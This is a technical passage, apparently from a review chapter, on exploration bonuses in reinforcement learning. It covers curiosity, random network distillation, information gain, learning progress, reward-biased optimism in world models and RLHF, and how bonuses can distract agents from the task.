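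In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents scored lower than a random agent, which is a weak baseline. Where the agents did well, Burda and colleagues partly credit game designers, who tend to place rewards along the way to new scenes. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting bricks scores points and also leaves a more complicated pattern to predict. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. In a version of *Pong* where curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

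To test the television problem, the researchers built a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, although in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently. The inverse model had worked despite white noise in Doom, but the agent could not influence that noise. In the maze, a change of picture shows that the agent has just changed the channel, so representing the screen helps an encoder trained to identify actions.

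### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept the random encoder and dropped the forward prediction. A fixed random network $f$ turns an observation into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce them from the same observation:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \|\hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

The predictor sees the coin after it has landed, so it only has to learn the numbers for heads and for tails. After that, its error is zero however often the agent flips the coin. The error is small in familiar places and usually large in new ones, because neural networks tend to make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data. The researchers checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and its error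 on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the target, a model that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the first is useful for exploration. Random network distillation (RND) removes the second because its target is a fixed function of the observation, and the third because the designer can give the predictor and target networks similar architectures.

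The size of the error varies greatly between games and during training, which would make a fixed $\beta$ hard to choose. RND therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns. It also normalizes each part of the observation to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then clips the result to between −5 and 5. The random network's parameters never change, so it cannot adapt to the scale of the images, and without this normalization it may give almost the same output for every observation.

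The agent then estimates two values, one for each kind of reward, and adds them:

$$\hat V(s) = \hat V_E(s) + \hat V_I(s)$$

The extrinsic return ends when the game does, but the intrinsic return continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player attempting a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room. If a failed jump ended all future curiosity reward, the player would be too cautious to try. In fact, the player only has to replay the beginning, which is boring. The extrinsic return should still end with the game, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose, and repeat this forever.

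Using two value estimates also allows a different discount factor for each reward. The best results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, came from discount factors of 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value at 0.999 and 5% at 0.99. Using two value estimates instead of one did not help when both returns ended with the game, though the researchers had expected it to.

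The next table gives final average scores on six hard games. The forward-prediction agent had the same design as RND but predicted the random features of the next observation.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward prediction | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
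| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND's 2018 score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was a record for an agent without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, but the forward-prediction agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The test set-up sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through. Its prediction error there stayed high, as it would in front of a noisy television.

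Once RND agents had collected all the reward they could reliably get, they often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that they did this because such moments are hard to survive and so remain rare in the training data. RND also failed to explore over long horizons. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last two doors stand one behind the other. To open both, an agent must leave two easier doors closed and give up their immediate reward, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for this.

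RND does not fully solve the television problem either. A coin shows only two pictures, but a screen of static with 100 black or white pixels can show about $10^{30}$. RND's target for each picture is fixed, but almost every picture is new, so the error will fall only if the predictor generalises from the pictures it has already seen.

### How much the bonuses help across Atari

The record on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from one learning algorithm trained on nearly two billion frames, while earlier bonuses had used other algorithms and often far less data. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames on each of 60 games. Rainbow combines several improvements to deep Q-networks. They also tested two methods without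 a bonus: ordinary random exploration and noisy networks, which explore by adding random noise to a network's weights.

| Game | Random exploration | RND | Curiosity module | Visit counts | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
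| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 27,028 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 2,229 | 9,719 |

The visit counts column shows results for an older method that estimates how often the agent has seen similar states. It did about as well as RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and both beat random exploration by a wide margin. But across all 60 games, RND's average score was higher than random exploration's in 25, lower in 34 and equal in one, and many of the differences were small. The methods that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse on the other games. Only noisy networks improved results across the whole set.

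The researchers had tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was standard. Tuning RND and visit counts on five easier games instead changed the overall result little. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make the bonuses redundant. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without reaching it repeatedly. The choice of learning algorithm matters, since Rainbow with random exploration scored three times as high on *Private Eye* as RND had with PPO.

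However, the comparison did not test the full RND system. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), notes that the researchers used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques critical to RND's final performance. The results therefore show that adding a curiosity bonus to a strong agent rarely helps on Atari, but they do not show whether the complete 2018 system was better than its parts.

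### Disagreement and information gain

Another way to deal with noise, besides changing what the agent predicts, is to reward only the part of the prediction error that comes from ignorance. Flennerhag and colleagues did this for value estimates by measuring how much several critics disagreed, and the same approach works with several models of the environment. For the fair coin, every model eventually predicts 0.5, so the models agree and the reward falls to zero, even though each model still has a prediction error on every flip.

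Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, turn disagreement into an estimate of information gain, which is how much the agent expects one more observation to reduce its uncertainty about the environment. Their models predict every component $j$ of the next state, and also the reward. If the models' predictions for a component have variance $\sigma_j^2$ and the environment's own noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the bonus is

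$$I(s,a) = \sum_j \log\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This is an upper bound on the information gain, and it is exact if the agent's beliefs have a normal distribution. The disagreement is divided by the noise because the agent learns less from a noisy observation. With a disagreement of 1 and noise of 1, the bound is 0.69. If the designer underestimates the noise as 0.01, the calculated bound rises to 4.6, and the agent will spend too long on the same observation before the models agree.

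The policy maximises the value estimate plus two bonuses, one for varied actions and one for information:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha_1 \log\pi(a|s) + \alpha_2\, I(s,a)\big]$$

Some earlier methods, including RND, used a fixed weight on the bonus, chosen by the designer. MaxInfoRL adjusts its weight, $\alpha_2$, during training by comparing the policy with a slowly updated copy of itself. $\alpha_2$ rises if the current policy would gather less information than the copy and falls if it would gather more. Because the target comes from the agent's own recent behaviour, the designer does not have to choose one for each task, but there is no fixed minimum for exploration.

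Sukhija and colleagues added MaxInfoRL to several existing algorithms and tested it on simulated control tasks, with five runs each. One competing method explored for the first quarter of training and then pursued only the task reward. Another tuned the weight automatically but quickly reduced it to zero. MaxInfoRL matched or beat them all. Its advantage was clear when the researchers penalised large actions, which can lead an agent to do nothing. It also learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. On a simulated humanoid that had to stand, walk and run using only camera images, it reached what Sukhija and colleagues believed to be the highest returns of any method that does not plan with a learned model. On a separate humanoid benchmark, it was slightly slower than its base algorithm at learning to stand, a task that needs little exploration.

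The method requires more computation because it trains several models just to calculate the bonus. Its convergence proof treats the bonus as an ordinary fixed reward, although the bonus shrinks as the agent learns, and the guarantee on how fast it approaches the best possible reward covers only problems with a single decision. As with several critics, if the models share a mistake, their predictions will agree too early. The agent can also earn a bonus for information that isn't useful. If the television shows a long documentary instead of static, every scene is learnable, the models' predictions of what comes next differ, and the agent earns a bonus for watching to the end.

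### Return plus predictive information

Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, propose an objective with a different notion of what is interesting. Their agent maximises

$$I(\{S_t, A_t\}; S_{t+1}) + \alpha V^\pi - \lambda\, I(A_t; S_t)$$

The first term is the predictive information, which measures how much knowing the current state and action reduces uncertainty about the next state. This term is zero if the next state is noise, because knowing the present does not help to predict it, or if the world never changes, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. The second term is the return, and the third is a penalty on complicated policies.

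One of their examples has two states. In the first, the agent can reliably stay or leave. In the second, it stays or leaves with equal probability whatever it does. When return has no weight and complexity has no penalty, the best policy stays in the reliable state three quarters of the time. The agent then spends a third of its time in the unreliable state, and the predictive information is about 0.59 bits per step. Always staying in the reliable state would give 0 bits, and staying there half the time would give 0.5.

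This reward does not fade with learning, because it does not measure the agent's ignorance. Even an agent that has a perfect model of the two-state world will keep leaving the reliable state. This avoids the collapse seen in Pathak's agent on level 3, but the agent will keep exploring instead of turning fully to the task unless the designer gives return enough weight.

### Learning progress

Rewarding the fall in prediction error, as in the table for the room and the coin, handles noise without several models or a special prediction target. Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent that works this way in 2007. Gershman describes it as seeking states where squared error will increase, but learning progress is a decrease in error. Gershman correctly concludes, however, that improvement is a better reward than current performance, because rewarding current performance can leave an agent stuck in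 unpredictable places.

The main difficulty is measuring progress. An agent does not know its average error, so it has to compare recent errors with earlier ones, and chance affects both. Suppose it rolls a fair die and always predicts 3.5. Its squared error averages 2.9 and never improves, but the averages from one set of ten rolls and the next typically differ by about 1.1. Half of the time this difference looks like progress, so an agent that picks the activity with the highest apparent progress will often pick the die. Comparing longer periods reduces the noise, but the agent then detects progress later, when it may already have learned most of what there was to learn.

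Some useful skills also show no progress at first. An agent at Mario's pit could fail hundreds of times before its first successful jump. Its error would stay flat until then, so the agent could not use this measure to tell the pit from the die.

Forgetting creates a loophole similar to the one in expected prediction error. If the agent's model learns the picture in the room, then forgets it while the agent is elsewhere, the error returns to 1 and relearning earns the full reward for progress again. Subtracting a penalty whenever the error rises would cancel this gain, apart from discounting. But an agent that measures its error only for its current activity won't detect the rise, so the penalty won't apply. Neural networks often forget old material as they learn new material, so an agent could earn these rewards without deliberate manipulation.

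### Competence progress

Progress can also refer to what an agent can do. Gershman describes a 2007 system by Schembri and colleagues in which several experts each learn their own way of acting, and a selector decides which one is in control. In an initial phase called childhood, the selector's reward is the TD error of the expert it has chosen. Stout and Barto developed a similar idea in 2010 for skills that run over many steps. These systems don't have to predict noisy images because they measure error only in expected reward.

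Suppose an expert reaches its goal in 20% of attempts, and its critic predicts this rate. If practice raises the success rate to 60%, the TD error averages +0.4 until the critic catches up, so the selector keeps choosing that expert while it improves. Another expert succeeds half the time by luck, and its critic correctly predicts 0.5. Its signed error averages zero, so the selector stops favoring it. Gershman groups both systems with methods that use unsigned errors, but the sign matters here. The lucky expert's unsigned error would stay at 0.5, and the selector would keep choosing it even though it wasn't improving.

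Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013), in *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements*, combine such fading rewards with permanent ones to explain why dopamine neurons respond to unexpected events, such as a light switching on, even if the animal has never associated the event with reward. Mirolli and colleagues propose that unexpected events act as temporary rewards. An animal that happens to switch on a light repeats what it just did, with variations, until it has learned which movement switches it on. By then the light is predictable and no longer rewarding, so the animal stops, unless the movement turns out to lead to food, which remains rewarding throughout life.

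They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to learn several skills before it could get any reward. When the conditions were complex enough, only the version with both kinds of reward reached high performance. This shows that the combination can work, but not that dopamine neurons implement it.

### What people choose to practise

According to Gershman, Ten and colleagues (2021) and Poli and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that people also prefer tasks on which their performance improves, and Poli and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for four-year-olds. People therefore tend to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for them.

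A preference for medium difficulty would not by itself show that people seek progress, because a person who simply liked uncertainty would make the same choices. If someone succeeds with probability $p$ and knows it, the average size of their surprise is $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The two explanations differ when a task stays at 50% however long people practise, because it then offers as much surprise as before but no progress. The preference for improvement is therefore stronger evidence that people seek progress.

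Gershman counts these findings as support for choosing goals by expected prediction error, but expected prediction error can differ from learning progress. A student who expects to improve from 50% to 60% this week, and does, has made progress without any positive prediction error. The student would have a reason to practise if goals were chosen by learning progress, but not if they were chosen by expected prediction error.

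Gershman also describes experiments by Chu and Schulz in 2023 with four- and five-year-olds. When asked to fetch a pencil from a wall, most children took one within easy reach. When invited to play a game to get the pencil, they tended to choose one they had to jump for. In a similar task, all the children who had to fetch stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed a spiral marked on the floor. When playing, the children tended to set themselves goals that took more effort than the task required. Jumping may simply be fun, though, and their choices do not show whether they expected to get better at it.

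## Choosing a model by the return it promises less its prediction error

An agent can correctly predict everything it sees and still be wrong about the option it should choose. Suppose it can take a guaranteed reward of 6 or pull a lever that gives 0 or 20 with equal probability, an average of 10. It tries each once, and the lever gives 0. If the agent only fits its data, it now values the lever at 0 and takes the safe option forever. Its predictions for the safe option are perfect, so it never sees an error that would correct its estimate for the lever.

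A curiosity bonus might send the agent back to the lever by changing its reward. Another approach changes the agent's beliefs instead. The agent scores each hypothesis about the world by the return it could expect if the hypothesis were true, minus a weighted penalty for how badly the hypothesis predicts past data. It then acts as if the highest-scoring hypothesis were true.

### The price of an optimistic belief

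In the lever example, a hypothesis is a guess at the average reward $\mu_i$ of each option. With half the squared error as the penalty, its score is

$$\alpha \max_i \mu_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{past tries}} (r - \mu_i)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the promised reward. Suppose the agent has taken the safe option so often that no other value than 6 is plausible. A hypothesis that makes the safe option best then scores $6\alpha$. A hypothesis that the lever is worth $\mu$ has to explain one observed 0, so it scores $\alpha\mu - \mu^2/2$, which is highest at $\mu = \alpha$.

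| $\alpha$ | Best guess for the lever | Score if the lever is best | Score if the safe option is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 12 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| 14 | 14 | 98 | 84 |

At $\alpha = 14$, the agent acts as if the lever were worth 14 and pulls it. If it gets 20, the lever's observed average rises to 10, and the lever stays ahead even without the optimistic term. If it gets another 0, the best optimistic guess falls to 7 and scores only 49, so the agent goes back to the safe option.

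Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, show that for normally distributed rewards the whole procedure reduces to choosing the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward so far} + \frac{\alpha}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the option. The agent therefore gets an exploration bonus without a separate estimate of its uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble.

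### Why fitting the data favours pessimism

Kumar and Becker introduced the method in 1982 as reward-biased maximum likelihood, where maximum likelihood means choosing the hypothesis that makes the observed data most probable. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) recounts the argument behind it. An agent that keeps acting on its best-fitting hypothesis eventually learns the true consequences of the actions it takes. The return the hypothesis predicts then equals what the agent's policy earns, which cannot be more than the best policy would earn. So the hypothesis cannot go on overestimating the best achievable return, but it may go on underestimating it, because the agent never tries the better actions it has ruled out.

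To offset this bias, Kumar and Becker add the promised reward to the log-likelihood:

$$\alpha(t)\,J(\theta) + \sum_{\tau<t} \log p_\theta(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_\tau, a_\tau)$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the best long-run average reward under hypothesis $\theta$. The weight $\alpha(t)$ must grow without limit, but more slowly than $t$. If it stayed at 10 in the lever example, the agent would never return to the lever. If it grew as $\sqrt{t}$, the agent would return after about 150 steps. If it grew as $10t$, the optimistic term would grow as fast as the data, and the agent would take the inferior safe option about 40% of the time forever.

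The original proof shows only that the average reward approaches the best possible. Later proofs bound the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. Hung and colleagues set $\alpha(t) = \sqrt{t}$ for problems in which reward depends linearly on known features, and regret then grows roughly as the square root of time. When the options are separate, as in the lever example, regret can grow as slowly as $\log t$, but the proof holds only if the weight is at least $256\sigma^2/\Delta$ times $\log t$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best options. In the lever example, that is $6{,}400 \log t$, which would make the agent explore far more than it needs to. The gap is also unknown in practice, so in simulations the designers estimated it and raised the weight gradually. Their method then did about as well as the best alternatives,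 and often slightly better, with much less computation than the methods that came closest to it.

### Past errors and future errors

Like the score, the objective of a risk-averse agent subtracts prediction error from return. But a risk-averse agent subtracts the errors it expects in the future, so it avoids the lever. The score subtracts errors on data already collected. These errors lower the score of a hypothesis rather than the value of an action, so the policy is neither rewarded nor penalized when its next prediction is wrong.

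An agent that seeks prediction error may pull a lever forever because the outcome stays unpredictable. An optimistic agent using this method pulls it only while some plausible hypothesis makes it the best option, and does not investigate an unfamiliar room if every plausible hypothesis predicts little reward there. Maximising expected prediction error also favours low expectations, whereas this method favours high ones, up to the point where they fit the data too badly.

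### Maximize to Explore

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, extend the idea to general reinforcement learning problems. Before each episode $k$, the agent chooses

$$f_k = \arg\max_f \big[\,V_f(s_1) - \eta\, L_{k-1}(f)\,\big]$$

where $V_f(s_1)$ is the best return from the starting state under hypothesis $f$, and $L_{k-1}(f)$ is its total loss on earlier episodes. The weight $\eta$ is now on the loss, so a small $\eta$ means more optimism. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the method becomes an ordinary actor-critic agent whose critic only fits the data.

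A hypothesis can be a model of the environment, with the negative log-likelihood as its loss. It can also be a set of action values, whose loss is the squared TD error minus the smallest squared error that any candidate prediction could achieve against the same targets. The subtraction removes the error due to chance. For the lever, the correct estimate of 10 has a squared error of 100 on every pull, but no estimate does better on average, so its loss is about zero. An estimate of 6 has an average squared error of 116 and a loss of 16 per pull.

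The algorithm uses a value of $\eta$ set in advance, proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. The loss adds up over episodes while $\eta$ stays the same, so the data gradually outweigh the model's expected return. Regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so running four times as many episodes roughly halves the average shortfall per episode.

The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. The first is the amount by which the selected hypothesis predicts a lower return than the true one. Because the true hypothesis was also a candidate, this can happen only if the selected one fits past data better, and chance limits how much better it can fit. The second is the amount by which the selected hypothesis predicts a higher return than its policy earns. When this happens, the agent collects evidence against that hypothesis. The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to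 be among the candidates. The environment must also have a low "generalised eluder coefficient", which roughly means that a hypothesis cannot keep fitting all past data while mispredicting what comes next. The agent must also find the exact maximum of the objective, which neural network training does not ensure.

Liu and colleagues built two practical versions and tested them on simulated robots, including on sparse-reward tasks, where the robot received a reward only on reaching a target speed or position. The version with action values added an optimistic term to TD3. Rewarding high values alone could make training unstable, so they rewarded the gap between the value of the policy's action and that of a random action. This departs from the theory because it favors a critic that values the policy's action above others, rather than one that predicts a high return overall. TD3 failed on many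 of the sparse-reward tasks, and the optimistic term improved results significantly. The version with a learned model also outperformed its base algorithm. Each result is an average of five runs, and on the robot tasks they compared each version only with its base algorithm.

### Optimistic world models

Some agents learn a model of the environment from real experience and then train their policy on imagined experience from the model. DreamerV3 and STORM are two well-known examples. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that these agents can fall into the trap Kumar and Becker described, because the model learns only to fit the data and the policy trusts the model. They add an optimistic dynamics loss to the model's training:

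$$-\alpha \sum_\ell A_\ell \log p(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell)$$

The advantage $A_\ell$ is positive when an imagined trajectory is better than the critic predicted. This loss then makes the environment's response more likely, whereas an actor's update would make the agent's action more likely. If an imagined jump sometimes reaches a ledge with a reward, the loss slightly raises the probability the model gives to jumps succeeding, while the ordinary loss pulls the model back towards the real data. Another term keeps the model's predictions from becoming too certain.

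On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game, the loss raised DreamerV3's average score from 97% to 153% of the human level. Almost all of this gain, about 54 percentage points, came from *Up N Down* and *Krull*. The average gain on the other 24 games was under 2 points. A few exceptional runs produced the improvement on *Krull*, since the average of the middle half of runs fell from 8,737 to 7,213. STORM improved only from 76% to 81%. Its average on *Private Eye* rose from 116 to 2,120, but its median stayed at 100, and it got worse at *Pong* and several other games.

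The results on control tasks with sparse rewards are more consistent with better exploration. On the sparse version of Acrobot, DreamerV3's average score rose from 8 to 35 with direct state observations and from 14 to 39 with images. These scores are still very low out of a possible 1,000.

### Learning from preferences

Optimism takes a different form when the reward itself is unknown. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A reward function $r$ is trained to predict their choices, and the policy then maximises $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. In the online version, the new policy generates the next answers to be compared. If the policy rarely produces a certain good answer, nobody compares that answer, and its estimated reward may stay too low.

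Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, choose the reward function by

$$\min_r \big[\,\ell(r) - \alpha J^*(r)\,\big]$$

where $\ell(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the comparisons and $J^*(r)$ is the highest value any policy could achieve under $r$, including the penalty. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) identifies the same formula behind several methods and notes that it overestimates uncertain rewards, which encourages the policy to try those answers. One of these methods, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), comes with a proof that it explores efficiently.

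Adding the same constant to every reward raises the predicted return without changing the prediction error, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. For example, rewards of 101 and 100 fit the comparisons as well as rewards of 1 and 0 and lead to the same policy, but the predicted return is 100 higher. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero over answers from a fixed calibration policy. The predicted return can then rise only if other answers are scored higher relative to the calibration answers, and in practice the bonus lowers the probability of the calibration answers.

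Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that without such adjustments the bonus does not encourage exploration. With the usual penalty, the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged. With several other penalties, it favours answers that the reference model already gives often. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy gives each half the time. With the forward KL divergence as the penalty, the bonus pushes up the first answer with a strength of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and the second with a strength of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

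The published methods avoid this problem through approximations that work only with the usual penalty. Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that also favour rare answers under other penalties. They trained two language models for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human judges. Under the usual penalty, the new bonuses raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 79.7–81.0% for one model and from 73.1% to 74.3–75.0% for the other. The unadjusted bonus made no difference under this penalty, as expected from the proof, and lowered the win rate in three of four tests with other penalties.

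The gains were larger where good answers were rare. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Given 16 attempts per problem, models trained with the new bonuses solved 28–29% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 23% for models trained without a bonus.

### Pessimism for fixed datasets

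Optimism relies on the agent being able to test its estimates by trying the options. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot do this, so its overestimates persist. Reversing the sign of the return term corrects for this by favouring hypotheses that predict low return. For separate options, the score becomes the average reward minus $\alpha/2n$.

Suppose a dataset contains thousands of tries of an option that always gives 6, and a single try of another option, which gave 20. An agent that only fits the data chooses the second. With $\alpha = 30$, the second option scores $20 - 15 = 5$, and the agent chooses the first. This caution can lead the agent to choose the worse option, since the second may really be worth 20. If $\alpha$ is too large, the agent picks whatever the dataset contains most of.

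Cen and colleagues use the same formula for both situations and change only the sign of $\alpha$. Reversing the sign makes training hold the policy close to the calibration answers instead of pushing it away from them. They show that this gives a theoretical basis for existing methods that keep a policy near its training data.

### When the weight is wrong

If the promised return has too much weight, the agent chooses a model that promises a high return even when the data contradict it. Suppose an option has given 0 on all 100 tries, and the safe option still gives 6. At $\alpha = 1{,}300$, the highest-scoring hypothesis is that the useless option is worth 13. The agent tries it nine more times before the accumulated prediction errors outweigh the promised return.

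The mistake corrects itself because $\alpha$ stays fixed while the total error grows. This no longer happens if training uses the average error, because more data then don't increase the weight of the error term. Using a constant $\alpha$ with the average error is equivalent to using the total error with an $\alpha$ that grows in proportion to time, which is the case in which the agent never stopped returning to the inferior option. Mete and colleagues use a constant $\alpha$ with an average loss, although the theory requires it to shrink towards zero. They set it to 0.0001, because performance collapsed at 0.1 in their tests, and say that an adaptive schedule might work better. Li and colleagues also found that too large a bonus harmed training, while too small a bonus had no effect.

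Even with a well-chosen weight, the agent has to act on a model's predicted return to find out that it is too high. In the helicopter task, where one bad action can cause a crash, this test could destroy the helicopter.

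## How exploration bonuses change the task, and ways to prevent it

An optimistic agent still pursues the task reward, even when it is wrong about where to find it. An agent with an exploration bonus also pursues the bonus, and if the bonus is large enough, the best policy may ignore the task.

Suppose an agent can take a goal worth 5, which ends the episode, or stay where it is and collect a bonus of 1 per step, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth $10\beta$, so it beats the goal once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. Staying for $n$ steps and then taking the goal is worth

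$$10\beta + 0.9^n\,(5 - 10\beta)$$

Above the threshold, every extra step of delay raises this total, so the agent never takes the goal.

The conflict is milder if the bonus fades. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and each step of staying halves the bonus, so the agent gets 2, then 1, then 0.5. Waiting one step lowers the value of the goal from 5 to 4.5, so the agent stays for two steps, gains nothing from a third, and takes the goal. Once the bonus has faded for good, the agent will go straight to the goal, but before then it may meet the same distraction in hundreds of unfamiliar places.

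A fading bonus also makes the reward depend on history. The same action in the same state might earn a reward of 2 the first time and 0.5 the third time, so a critic given only the current state cannot predict the reward. Some bonuses reset every episode, so more training does not remove their conflict with the task.

### Procrastination, danger and parking

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated 3D mazes, where each visit to a goal earned 10 points. The standard controls let agents fire a gadget at walls, which was useless for the task. Agents with Pathak's curiosity module learned to fire it until they ran out of ammunition.

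Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) compare this behaviour to procrastination in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a shot's effect on the wall is predictable in theory but too hard for the agent's model to learn. A bonus can therefore last even without the randomness of the noisy-television problem.

The next table gives averages over 30 runs. The last two columns show how much of the maze the agents covered without task reward.

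| Method | Points, distant goals | Area covered | Area covered, firing disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 8.6 | 191 | 217 |
| Curiosity module | 11.2 | 72 | 87 |
| Reachability bonus | 24.7 | 475 | 492 |

Without a task reward, curious agents explored less than half as much as agents with no bonus. Disabling the gadget hardly helped, and Savinov and colleagues suspect that the agents then stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view a lot.

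Savinov and colleagues proposed the reachability bonus in the last row as a remedy. The agent stores observations from the current episode and earns a bonus only when a new observation would take more than a few steps to reach from the stored ones. The view after a shot is one step away from the view before it, so firing earns nothing. This bonus can still interfere with the task. On a puzzle with frequent rewards, agents with the bonus scored 19.9, compared with 22.8 for agents without one, although a version that kept training its distance estimates scored 22.9. In another task, Savinov and colleagues rewarded agents for the area they covered, measured from the agents' true coordinates. These agents sometimes ran around too much and failed to collect all the valuable objects, even though their bonus involved no prediction errors.

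An exploration bonus can also lead an agent to repeat dangerous actions, as when RND agents kept jumping over a skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over an episode in which an agent passed through 17 rooms. Eight of the spikes they identified came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four came when it lost a life.

A bonus that would normally fade becomes permanent if the agent stops learning. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that train in a simulator and then run in the real world without further updates. The goal is for the policy to collect data along the edge of the region where the simulator is reliable. When the bonus depended only on how close the agent was to this edge, the agent went to one part of the edge and stayed there, a behavior the paper calls parking. In five runs on a two-dimensional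 navigation task, its average speed along the edge was close to zero.

Their remedy rewards the agent for moving in the right direction. One part of the reward draws it towards the edge and almost telescopes, so its total over a closed loop is close to zero. The other part rewards moving along the edge in a fixed direction, which deliberately creates the kind of rewarded loop that the simulated cyclist found by accident. The trained agent circled the edge, and when the designers restored the task reward, it circled first and ran to the goal near the end of the episode. However, they specified the uncertain region by hand instead of estimating it. With more than two dimensions, there is also no single direction in which to circle, so an agent could repeat one small orbit and miss the rest of the boundary.

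### Taking the bonus back

One way to protect the task is to pay the bonus and later reclaim it. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, do this at the end of each episode. If an episode has $N$ steps and step $n$ pays a bonus of $F_n$, their method, PBIM, replaces the bonus for the last step with

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

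Dividing by powers of $\gamma$ offsets the discounting, so the discounted bonuses add up to zero on every path and the returns of different policies differ only in task reward. This extends the shaping theorem to bonuses that depend on the agent's history. The set of best policies stays the same if every episode ends and no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Episodes must end because an agent that could stay in the bonus state forever would never have its $10\beta$ subtracted. RND and the curiosity module meet the second condition, but empowerment, a bonus for having influence over future states, does not.

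Subtracting the earlier bonuses at the end of an episode can mislead the agent early in training. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that stays for 20 steps before taking the goal loses about 72 on the step that earns it 5, so it may learn to assign the goal a very low value. Forbes and colleagues therefore recommend a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final deduction averages zero.

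The method works by delaying the agent's discovery that the bonus is worthless, and the agent explores in the meantime. Forbes and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where the agent had to carry a key to a door and reach a goal. The bonus for a position shrank with each visit and reset every episode.
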